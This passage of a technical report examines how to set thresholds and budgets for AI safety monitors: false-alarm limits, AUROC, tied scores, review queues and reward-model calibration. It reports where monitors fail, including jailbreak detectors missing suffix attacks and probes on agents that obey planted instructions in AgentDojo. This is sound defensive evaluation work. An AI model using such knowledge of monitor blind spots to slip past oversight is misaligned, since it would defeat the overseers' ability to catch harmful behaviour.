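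A company more worried about misses can limit the miss rate by applying the same procedure to harmful cases, although 59 independent harmful cases are usually much harder to find than 59 harmless ones. Schirmer and colleagues limited the miss rate this way for the mathematics problems. Misses stayed within the limit, but low limits caused many false alarms.

An alarm can be useful even when it misses many failures. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer by adding up the risk over their steps. With a certified limit of 10% on the false-alarm rate, it caught 42.3% of failed tasks, typically 31 steps before the end, at an actual false-alarm rate of 6.6%. In a separate test with a limit of 20%, a stronger model stepped in only when the alarm went off, which happened in 38 of 70 reruns. It rescued 23 failures, as many as when it supervised every run.

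### Gao's four settings

Gao investigated whether probes with a high AUROC also make useful alarms. In each of four settings, Gao compared a monitor that used visible information such as the text, a probe on the model's activations, and a combination of the two. Gao then used separate harmless cases to set thresholds meant to limit the false-alarm rate to 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and applied them unchanged to the test cases. The table shows the combined monitor's results, with its actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

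| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Harmless cases for the threshold | AUROC | Detection at 5% limit | Detection at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
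| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required 80% detection at both limits, and no setting reached it. Adding the activations did help in the first two settings, raising detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR.

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which the data an agent retrieves contains an attacker's instructions. Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times, and the monitor read the agent's state before the agent acted on those instructions. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. Of the 82 test cases, 75 included a safe attempt, 38 included an unsafe one, and 31 included both.

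A secondary probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo. At the 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 harmful cases, and at the 10% limit it caught four. These results differ partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the alarms cover sets of ten. A set of ten safe attempts has a higher maximum score than a single attempt, which raises the threshold. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and reset the threshold, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. These counts are small, and the 38 harmful cases were below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

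The settings failed for three different reasons. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set a threshold, since even a 10% limit on false alarms needs 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero is not evidence of good performance. This failure came from too little data, not from scores that rank cases wrongly or misstate the level of risk. The scores may be excellent, but only more harmless cases can show how high such cases score.

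LASR had plenty of harmless cases and stayed within both limits, but it still missed 28% of refusals at the 5% limit. The safety margin in the threshold explains little of this. When Gao set the threshold at the sample's own 5% point, with no margin, the activation probe caught 75% of refusals, up from 72%. Many refusals score in the same range as the highest-scoring harmless cases, and neither recalibration nor a better threshold can correct this ranking error.

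On AgentDojo, the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate didn't hold that rate on new cases. The activation probe raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and the other two main monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the new cases had resembled the old ones, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. This failure is closest to an error of level, because the same score now corresponds to a different frequency of false alarms. The monitors might still rank the new cases as well as before. When scores misstate the level of risk, a threshold based on false alarms works on new cases only if the scores misstate it in the same way there.

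A monitor can also stay within the limit overall but exceed it for one group of users. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of AgentDojo cases overall, but in 14.3% of those involving the workplace chat service Slack.

### Separation among the highest scores

AUROC gives every harmless case equal weight, but detection at a 5% false-alarm limit depends only on how harmful cases compare with the highest-scoring 5% of harmless ones. Suppose every harmful case gets the same score, which is higher than the scores of 94% of harmless cases and lower than those of the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, yet the monitor catches no harmful cases at a 5% limit and all of them at a 7% limit.

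In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern. They used four models and twelve families of attack to test detectors meant to identify jailbreaks from a model's internal signals. One family, SAA, adds a specially chosen string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for these attacks. It caught 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

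Other detectors failed to rank attacks above harmless prompts. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA, so it scored most of the attacks below most harmless prompts. A slightly looser false-alarm limit would have greatly improved MTK's detection rate on Llama-2, but not HiddenDetect's on Llama-3. At a 1% limit, none of the detectors that used internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, even though average AUROCs reached 0.96.

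MTK compares each prompt with reference examples, and changing those examples did improve detection of SAA attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a third of one set of harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

The tool that ranks cases best overall may therefore be the wrong choice for a strict false-alarm limit. Alfano and colleagues also tested their probe, which was trained on long transcripts, on single requests about cybersecurity. It had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but all three text-based classifiers ranked requests better at false-alarm rates below 10%. In Gao's LASR setting, training the probe to separate the highest scores lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% limit from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms.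 Gao made this change after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

Researchers often set thresholds on curated collections of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from one such collection, Dolly, then applied the thresholds to requests that real people had sent to chatbots. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless requests in ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection of real requests, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. MTK's reference examples included other Dolly prompts, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real requests, which lowered the threshold. The small sample doesn't explain the excess, since setting the threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave MTK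 fewer false alarms.

Setting the threshold on real requests brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% had come from a threshold that flagged almost a quarter of harmless requests in ToxicChat.

A low false-alarm rate in the original sample does not protect against such a change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity, whose threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. If the replies had been independent, the formula for the minimum sample would have put each model's true false-alarm rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. After changes to the request templates and the format of the source material, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

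The cyber-misuse probe's false-alarm rate also varied with the source of the traffic. It was 5.4% on the whole test set, close to the 5% limit. But the same threshold flagged 2.5% of harmless transcripts from Alfano and colleagues' synthetic data, 6.9% of those from deployment and 19.3% of those from a security-testing company, although the last figure has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset. A company that runs mostly coding agents could lower the threshold and catch more misuse within its 5% limit, while one that serves security researchers might have to raise it.

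An update to the monitored model can also change a probe's scores, since the probe reads that model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) kept probes fixed while the models underwent changes such as quantization, which stores weights less precisely. The damage depended on the types of update and monitor.

Companies can watch for these changes without labels by comparing incoming scores with older ones. The system in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests, with false-alarm rates of 2–10% depending on the classifier. A rise in harmful traffic would also change the scores, so an alert doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, but it is a reason to check the threshold on new harmless cases.

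### Coarse and tied scores

A monitor with few distinct scores can't flag anything if the false-alarm limit is too low. Monitor B gives its top score to 19.6% of harmless transcripts, so it can't flag any transcripts at a limit of 5% or 10%. Monitor A gives its top score to 1.4% of harmless transcripts, so it can't flag any at a limit of 1%.

The company could use its full false-alarm limit by flagging a random share of the transcripts tied at one score. A 5% limit allows 495 false alarms. With A, the company could flag all the transcripts scored 0.9 and a random 46% of those scored 0.5, which would catch about 75 of the 100 harmful transcripts instead of 60. With B, it could flag about a quarter of the top group, which would catch about 15.

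When scores tie, it also matters whether the monitor flags only scores above the threshold or also those equal to it. If B flagged everything at or above 0.03, its false-alarm rate would rise from zero to 19.6%. A rounding error in the software behind *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failures while an agent is working, made it flag tied scores and inflated the false-alarm rate in several runs. With the error corrected and a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of the 48 runs raised no alarms, because too many successful tasks had reached the highest risk category.

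Integer scores cause a milder version of the problem. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues could have allowed false alarms in up to 38 of their 3,846 harmless validation transcripts. Kimi K3, which scored passages in whole numbers from 0 to 100, flagged only 23, because the next lower threshold would have flagged more than 38.

Scores can crowd together without being tied. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a language model judged reasoning, and its score was the probability of answering "YES". Depending on the model and dataset, between 68% and 96% of the scores lay near 0 or 1. Yet at the cutoff for the top 5%, only one or two items had exactly the same score, because the others differed in later decimal places. Rounding such scores before storing them could create ties that the monitor didn't produce.

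Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with rare events. *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events* (Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, 2021) examines forecasts from 50 simulations of the same weather, where the probability of heavy rain is the share of simulations that produce it. Rain above 50 mm in a day occurred in about 1% of cases, and often none of the simulations produced it. Those forecasts were all tied at zero, although some of the days were riskier than others.

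Ben Bouallègue and Richardson broke the ties using the average rainfall across the simulations. This raised the AUROC to about the value that a smooth curve fitted to the original forecasts had predicted. The extra detail helped only users with a cost-loss ratio below 2%. An overseer looking for rare but severe misconduct may have a ratio that low, and could use a probe's score to rank transcripts that a language model has given the same whole-number score.

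## Review budgets and triage

A review team often has time to read only a fixed number of transcripts, whatever scores the monitor gives them. It starts with the highest-scoring transcript and works down the list until time runs out. The team doesn't have to choose a threshold, and only the order of the scores matters.

### Spending a fixed number of reviews

With a budget of 200 reviews, a team using Monitor A reads every transcript scored 0.9 and finds 60 harmful ones. Monitor B gives its top score to 2,000 transcripts, so a team using B has to pick 200 of them at random and finds about 6. A team picking 200 at random from the whole collection would find about 2.

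| Reviews | Harmful transcripts found with A | Harmful transcripts found with B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 6 |
| 500 | 72 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 96 | 75 |

A's inflated scores don't change which transcripts the team reviews here. Squaring the scores, or replacing them with the true harm rates, leaves the same 200 transcripts at the top. But if A's scores of 0.9 and 0.5 were merged into 0.7, the team would draw its 200 transcripts from a group of 1,000 with a harm rate of 9.2%, and it would find about 18 harmful ones instead of 60.

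Some teams review the cases where a tool is least confident instead of those with the highest scores. *Safety-Flag* tested this on general-purpose models used as moderators. Correcting each model's overconfidence with a single factor reduced its calibration error 2.8- to 6.0-fold but kept the items in the same order of confidence, so reviewers with a fixed budget would have read the same ones. Better calibration also didn't guarantee a more useful review queue. OLMo-2-7B had a lower calibration error than Gemma-2-9B (12.7% against 16.8%), but sending reviewers the items it was least confident about lowered its error rate on the remaining items by only about a quarter, averaged over all possible budgets, compared with about half for Gemma.

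A queue that puts the least confident cases first does depend on the level of the scores, because "least confident" means closest to 0.5. Monitor A's least confident group is the 800 transcripts scored 0.5, and 200 reviews there would find only 8 harmful ones. After recalibration, the group closest to 0.5 has a 30% harm rate, and 200 reviews would find 60. The single-factor correction in *Safety-Flag* left the queue unchanged because it keeps a score of 0.5 at 0.5. A correction for a different base rate would have moved that score.

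### Choosing how many reviews to pay for

To decide how many reviewers to hire, the company needs to know what one more review is likely to find, which the order of the list doesn't show. It can then apply the rule of acting above C/L to the next transcript on the list. The figures below are for Monitor A, at the earlier prices of 1 unit for a review and 50 for a miss.

| Reviews already done | Next score | True harm rate | True value of one more review | Value at face value |
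|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.9 | 30% | 15 | 45 |
| 200 to 999 | 0.5 | 4% | 2 | 25 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.04 | 5 |

The true harm rates justify 1,000 reviews. If the company took the scores at face value, it would pay for all 10,000, because even the last transcript on the list would seem worth five times the cost of reading it. A manager who already has 200 reviews and is considering 800 more would expect the extra reviews to find 400 harmful transcripts, but they would find 32.

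Monitor B's scores lead to the right budget for its own list, which is 2,000 reviews. That is twice the right budget for Monitor A's list, yet it uncovers fewer harmful transcripts than 1,000 reviews of A's list would.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a score can support the best decisions at a given threshold even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere. To set its budget, the company therefore only has to find where on A's list the harm rate falls below 2%.

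Ordinary reviews won't reveal that place if they stop too early. After 200 reviews, the team knows that about 30% of A's top group is harmful but has learned nothing about the next group. A small sample from that group may mislead the team. If 4% of the group is harmful, a sample of 50 transcripts has a 13% chance of including no harmful ones.

A fixed budget also doesn't grow when harm becomes more common. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 transcripts are harmful one week instead of 100, and A scores harmful and harmless transcripts as it did before. About 317 transcripts now get a score of 0.9, of which 180 are harmful. The 200 reviews find about 113 of the 300 harmful transcripts, so the share found drops from 60% to 38%. Reviewing every transcript that scored at least 0.9 would have kept the share at 60%, but the company would have needed more reviewers. The company can notice the problem because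 some transcripts with the top score now go unread, which didn't happen before.

Real queues are harder to plan because cases keep arriving and reviewers have different skills. *QUEST* (Makhijani et al., 2021) simulates content-moderation queues to plan capacity and decide which posts to review first. It describes a trade-off between waiting for the reviewer best suited to a post and getting the post reviewed quickly.

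### AUROC as an average over budgets

AUROC has a direct interpretation in terms of budgets. Suppose a company doesn't know what share of its transcripts it will be able to read, and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives the share of harmful cases it would find on average. In this report's notation, with ō for the base rate, it is

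average detection rate = ō/2 + (1 − ō) × AUROC

Averaged over all review budgets, A finds 93% of the harmful transcripts and B finds 70%. But 90% of the budgets in that average are larger than 1,000 transcripts, and a team that can review only 200 will never have a budget that large. At 200 reviews, A finds ten times as many harmful transcripts as B, a difference that isn't apparent from their AUROCs of 0.935 and 0.702.

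The tool with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice for a particular budget. For example, a third monitor might give its top score to 80 harmful and 120 harmless transcripts and the same low score to all the others. Its AUROC would be 0.894, below A's, but with 200 reviews it would find 80 harmful transcripts, compared with 60 for A. With 1,000 reviews, it would find about 82, compared with 92 for A. Hand expects ROC curves to cross like this often, because developers usually compare tools that perform similarly.

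### Matching the metric to the decision rule

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, argue that which of two models is better depends on how users will turn scores into decisions. In their example, a naive Bayes classifier had the better AUROC (0.791 against 0.671), but a decision tree had the better Brier score (0.231 against 0.328).

The average loss from each model was calculated under several rules. The costs of a miss and a false alarm vary, and the cost proportion c is the cost of a miss divided by their combined cost. Every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

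| Rule | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use a threshold of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Error rate |
| Treat scores as probabilities and set the threshold from the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| Flag a share of cases equal to c | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUROC |

The naive Bayes model has the lowest loss in the table, 0.188, when users rely only on how it ranks cases, but users who treat its scores as probabilities would do better with the tree.

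The second row equals the Brier score exactly, for a reason that takes only a few lines. If scores are probabilities of harm, the right threshold is t = 1 − c. Scale the costs so that a miss costs 2(1 − t) and a false alarm costs 2t. A harmful case with a stated risk of p is missed at every threshold above p, and a harmless one causes a false alarm at every threshold below p. Averaging over all thresholds gives

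harmful case: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

harmless case: ∫ 2t dt from 0 to p = p²

which are the two Brier penalties. For the third row, the average loss is

ō(1 − ō)(1 − 2 × AUROC) + 1/3

The published figures imply equal numbers in the two classes, so the naive Bayes model gets 0.25 × (1 − 1.582) + 0.333 = 0.188.

Unlike a review budget, this third rule flags a share of cases that depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, c is 0.75 and the user flags three-quarters of all cases, however many reviewers there are. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat a fixed share as a separate rule, common in screening, and match it to the error rate at that cut-off. For a fixed number of reviews, the tool that finds the most harmful cases also makes the fewest errors, because each extra harmful case found removes one miss and one false alarm. With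 200 reviews, A makes 180 errors and B about 288.

Flagging a share equal to c also works badly when harm is rare. In the running example, a miss costs 49 more than a review that finds the harm, and a false alarm costs 1, so c is 0.98 and the company would read 9,800 transcripts. Averaged over all values of c, the loss at a 1% base rate is 0.325 for A and 0.329 for B. A's Brier score as issued is only 0.041, so under these assumptions it would be better to use A's scores than this rule, even though the scores are badly inflated. The naive Bayes model therefore did better partly because the data were balanced. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a version of the rule that combines the costs with the base rate, and the average loss of that version depends only on AUROC.

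They recommend the Brier score for tools with reliable probabilities. For other tools, they recommend AUROC, or the Brier score after ideal recalibration if the user has enough data to choose thresholds that way.

Which of two current moderation models scores better can depend on the metric. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested several models on WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset. Kev-ft, a fine-tuned model, had a slightly higher AUROC than GPT-6-Luna (0.934 against 0.925) but a worse Brier score (0.123 against 0.108). The 95% intervals overlap on both measures, so this reversal could be due to chance.

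### The dispute over AUROC

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues were partly answering Hand, who had called AUROC "fundamentally incoherent". Hand assumes that users don't yet know their costs but will choose the best threshold once they do. A fair comparison would average each tool's loss over the same range of possible costs. AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but it weights each possible cost according to how the tool's own scores are distributed. It therefore compares two tools under different assumptions about how serious a miss is, although that depends on the problem, not the tool. Hand likens this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

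Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every tool. The original default distribution gave the most weight to roughly equal costs. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) introduced a new default for unbalanced problems, where equal costs are a less natural assumption.

In reply, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri's *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* dropped the assumption that users choose the best threshold for their costs. It assumed instead that users pick a case at random and set the threshold at its score, which makes every share of flagged cases equally likely. AUROC then measures expected loss without requiring different cost assumptions for different tools. The later paper adds that many researchers had misread Hand as showing that AUROC was worthless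 for any purpose.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve...*, accept that AUROC is coherent when resources allow someone to investigate only a share P of cases. Whether a case with a 91% risk gets a review should then depend on how many others score higher, so it is reasonable to compare tools at different thresholds. But they doubt that anyone considers investigating almost all cases as likely as investigating hardly any. If P is known, they recommend counting correct and incorrect decisions at that share instead of using AUROC.

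For a team with a known budget of 200 reviews, the number of harmful cases found in those reviews is more informative than either AUROC or the H measure. Flores and colleagues trace ranking measures back to fields such as information retrieval, where a page had room for a fixed number of results, however good they were. A review queue is similar because the team can check only a fixed number of cases.

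### Merging lists from different sources

So far we have assumed a single list of cases. Suppose the reviewers also receive 200 cases from a second stream of traffic. Another tool scored all of them 0.4, and half are harmful. The team now has 1,000 reviews to split between the two streams.

Suppose a team can review 1,000 transcripts from the merged list. If it sorts by raw score, it reads 200 transcripts from stream A scored 0.9 and 800 scored 0.5, finds 92 harmful ones, and never reaches the second stream. If it sorts by true harm rate, it first reads 200 transcripts from the second stream and finds 100 harmful ones. It then finds 60 more in A's top group and 24 in 600 transcripts from A's middle group, for a total of 184, twice as many as before.

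Each tool ranked its own cases correctly. The error arose because A's 0.5 corresponds to a 4% risk and the other tool's 0.4 to a 50% risk, so merging the scores put the lower-risk case first. Merging would have preserved the correct order if both tools had distorted the true risks by the same strictly increasing rule. A single tool can cause the same problem when it scores streams with different base rates, like the hacking and chemistry requests that no single adjustment could put in the right order.

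This mistake is hard to detect from AUROC. It halves the number of harmful cases found but lowers AUROC on the merged list only modestly, from 0.960 with the true rates to 0.920 with the raw scores.

If each stream has its own budget, the company doesn't need to compare scores between streams, but it must then decide how to split the reviews. A split in proportion to traffic would give the second stream about 20 of the 1,000 reviews and find about 101 harmful cases in total. To find as many harmful cases as possible, the company should keep moving reviews to whichever stream has the higher harm rate at its cut-off, and it needs accurate risk levels to identify that stream.

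Large moderation systems have to solve this problem. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta uses several models to flag posts for human review and calibrates their outputs into a single score that adapts to new trends. The paper also describes a scheduling system with separate queues. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that fits the reviewer's skills, such as languages, and then assigns the most valuable case in it. Comparing queues accurately therefore helps little when no available reviewer can read the language of the riskier one.

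### Weighting by severity and effort

The same scheduling system ranks cases by how many people are likely to see the post, how severe the violation is likely to be and how long the review will take. When a queue multiplies risk by severity, misstated risk levels can put cases in the wrong order even if the risk scores rank them correctly by risk.

Suppose A gives a score of 0.9 to a transcript with a severity of 1, and a score of 0.5 to a transcript with a severity of 5. Multiplying each score by severity gives 0.9 and 2.5, so the second transcript is reviewed first. But the true risks are 0.30 and 0.04, and multiplying those by severity gives 0.30 and 0.20, so the first transcript should be reviewed first. At these risks, the second transcript should get priority only if it is more than 7.5 times as severe as the first, but A's scores give it priority once it is more than 1.8 times as severe.

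If every transcript in A's middle group had a severity of 5 and every transcript in its top group had a severity of 1, a team with 200 reviews would use all of them on the middle group. It would find 8 harmful transcripts with a combined severity of 40, although the top group contained 60 harmful transcripts with a combined severity of 60.

Some errors of level are still harmless. Halving every score halves every product and keeps their order. Errors that change the ratios between scores can change that order, and the usual error from a base rate that differs between calibration and use is of this kind. For a classifier calibrated on balanced data, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to risks of 8.3% and 1% when 1% of cases are harmful. The first case is then about eight times as risky as the second, though its score is less than twice as high.

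Review time has a similar effect when the budget is in hours. If the transcript scored 0.9 takes an hour to read and the one scored 0.5 takes ten minutes, the true harm found per hour is 0.30 for the first and 0.24 for the second. The raw scores give 0.9 and 3.0, which reverses the order.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations, and add how easily a reviewer could correct the error, in one formula:

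review value = risk × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

A score that combines risk, ease and severity measures expected benefit only if the risk is calibrated, the sizes of the ease and severity values are meaningful, and losses from different cases can be added together. Even then, sorting cases by expected benefit per hour of review is only an approximation when reviews take different amounts of time, because the last long case may not fit into the remaining hours.

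One study compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, and reviewers could check 144. The two rankings caught almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum of 144. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors caught when ranking by review value, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone. Both rankings used the same risk scores, so the gain came from using information about the type of error.

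The second queue left more error unreviewed when Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by severity, because the most severe type of error was hard to correct. In the run that they broke down by type, the queue skipped every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. They assigned the ease and severity values themselves, by type of error. When they randomly changed the two components of ease by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the queue kept its advantage in corrected errors in 84% of trials. A company that cares more about preventing harm than correcting answers might reasonably give ease of correction less weight.

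### Skill that comes from pooling groups

Merging streams can also make a tool look better than it is. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes an imaginary planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather. Each day's temperature is a random draw from the island's usual range, and so is each forecast. The forecasters try to predict whether the temperature will be above zero. When both islands have an average temperature of zero, the skill scores are correctly zero. Making one island warmer and the other colder raises the Brier and ROC skill scores for the combined forecasts. When the climates are very different, the forecasts look almost perfect, though they are still random.

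The forecasts showed this skill only because they were higher on the warmer island. The equivalent in oversight is a monitor that scores each transcript only by the harm rate of the stream it came from. Suppose 1,000 transcripts come from a stream with a 10% harm rate and 10,000 from one with a 0.1% rate. Within each stream all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Across both streams the AUROC is 0.91, because 91% of the harmful transcripts but only 8% of the harmless ones come from the riskier stream.

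Whether that 0.91 is misleading depends on which streams a team reviews. A team reviewing both benefits from knowing that the first is a hundred times riskier than the second, because reading only the first would find ten times as much harm as reading at random. The monitor would not help a team assigned to a single stream.

Pooling also gives some groups more weight than others. In a second simulation, forecasts were worthless on one island and good on the other, where the event was much more common. The equitable threat score, which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones, was about 0 on the first island and 0.53 on the second. Combining the data gave a score of 0.50, because over 98% of the correctly forecast events came from the second island. The average of the two islands' scores is about 0.27.

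The effect was also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The pooled score was 0.415, but it fell to about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often such rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the results by area.

They recommend this kind of weighted average when there is enough data. A stream with few harmful cases will have a very uncertain AUROC, and averaging doesn't fix that. They also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature above the local median. This suits oversight less well, since a company wants to find harmful transcripts, not the worst half of each stream.

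Hamill and Juras also advise checking that forecasts with no skill get a score of zero. A company can do this by testing a dummy monitor that scores each transcript with the base rate of its stream. If the dummy gets a pooled AUROC of 0.91, a real monitor with the same result may have learned only to recognise which stream a transcript came from.

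## Reward models in selection and training

A company can merge review queues sensibly once it knows the harm rate in each. Comparing reward model scores across prompts is harder, because each prompt is in effect a separate queue and the usual training data provide no common scale across prompts.

### What comparisons can and cannot fix

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

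P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the logarithmic score of these probabilities, which makes it a logistic regression on differences between rewards.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that preference comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 5 and 4 to two answers to a cooking question, and 1 and 0 to two answers to a legal question. Adding 100 to both legal scores would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so the training data can't rule out the higher scores. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because annotators always compare answers to the same prompt. In practice one network scores all the prompts, so the constants won't be arbitrary,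 but nothing in training makes them track quality, and the legal answers could be better than the cooking ones despite their lower scores.

In principle, comparisons determine the size of the gaps between scores. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, a gap of 1 fits the data best. A gap of 3 ranks the answers in the same order but receives a larger penalty.

Because comparisons do not determine the reward offsets, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for an extra calibration step before developers use the rewards for purposes such as safety gating.

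### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on reward models use "calibrated" for at least three properties. The best of ten answers to a hard mathematics problem might have a 10% chance of being correct.

A preference model might give the top-ranked of ten answers to a prompt a 73% chance of beating the runner-up. It is calibrated if people prefer the favoured answer in 73% of pairs with that score. A model that predicts success might give the same answer a score of 0.1, and it is calibrated if 10% of answers with that score are correct. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a calibrated reward differently, as the share of a model's answers to the same prompt that an answer beats, with ties counted as half. The top-ranked answer beats the other nine and ties with itself, so it would get 0.95 even if all ten were wrong.

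Only the chance of success is a level in the sense this report uses. Calibrated preferences give the correct differences in score between answers to the same prompt, while a rank gives only the order of those answers.

Accuracy and calibration are separate properties even for preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models, measures accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. It separately measures the expected calibration error of the preference probabilities. It counts each pair in both orders because, in a dataset that always lists the preferred answer first, the first answer would otherwise always win.

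In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which reward models mostly have to pick the best of four answers. They converted each model's four rewards into probabilities of being the best and found that better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small slip there makes an answer entirely wrong.

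### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt, so it depends only on how the rewards rank those answers. A developer could apply a different strictly increasing function to each prompt's rewards and still keep the same answers.

The order at the very top matters most. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the selected answer as

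V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

Here u is an answer's rank among all the answers the model might give to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that rank. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the selected answer's rank. With 64 answers, the chance that the selected answer comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. A reward model that misjudges the top 1% can therefore select badly even if it orders the other 99% perfectly, and the errors would hardly affect its average accuracy.

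Whether sampling more answers eventually does harm depends on how the reward model errs. Suppose each reward is the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an extremely high reward is still good evidence of quality, and increasing n keeps improving the selected answer. If huge errors are common enough, an extremely high reward is more likely to come from an error than from a good answer, and with a large n the selected answer is little better than a random pick. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, selection can be worse than random. In one simulation with such errors, quality fell as n grew even though the rewards had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

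Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models on 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one model was given the answers without the questions, its accuracy was highest when choosing among 4 answers and had fallen by 6 percentage points by 256. The answers it scored in the top 1% were correct less often than average. With the questions included, there was no clear decline. In a wider test on public data, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

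Reward models can also rank answers poorly. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scoring methods, one of which measured only length, on five benchmarks with 32 answers to each question. In 30 of the 70 combinations of method and benchmark, picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than always picking the same position in the list, such as the seventh answer. This comparison is harsh because the position was chosen in hindsight as the best of the 32. With about 500 questions, luck alone could put the best position about four percentage points above a random pick. But a good reward model should beat a random pick by more than that. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order would not improve these results.

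### Stopping at the first good answer

Generating a fixed number of answers wastes computation when the first is good. A developer could stop at the first answer whose reward exceeds a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the prompt.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new answer as a box that costs c to open and contains a random reward v. The best policy is to stop once a reward reaches the bar τ at which another answer's expected improvement equals its cost:

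E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

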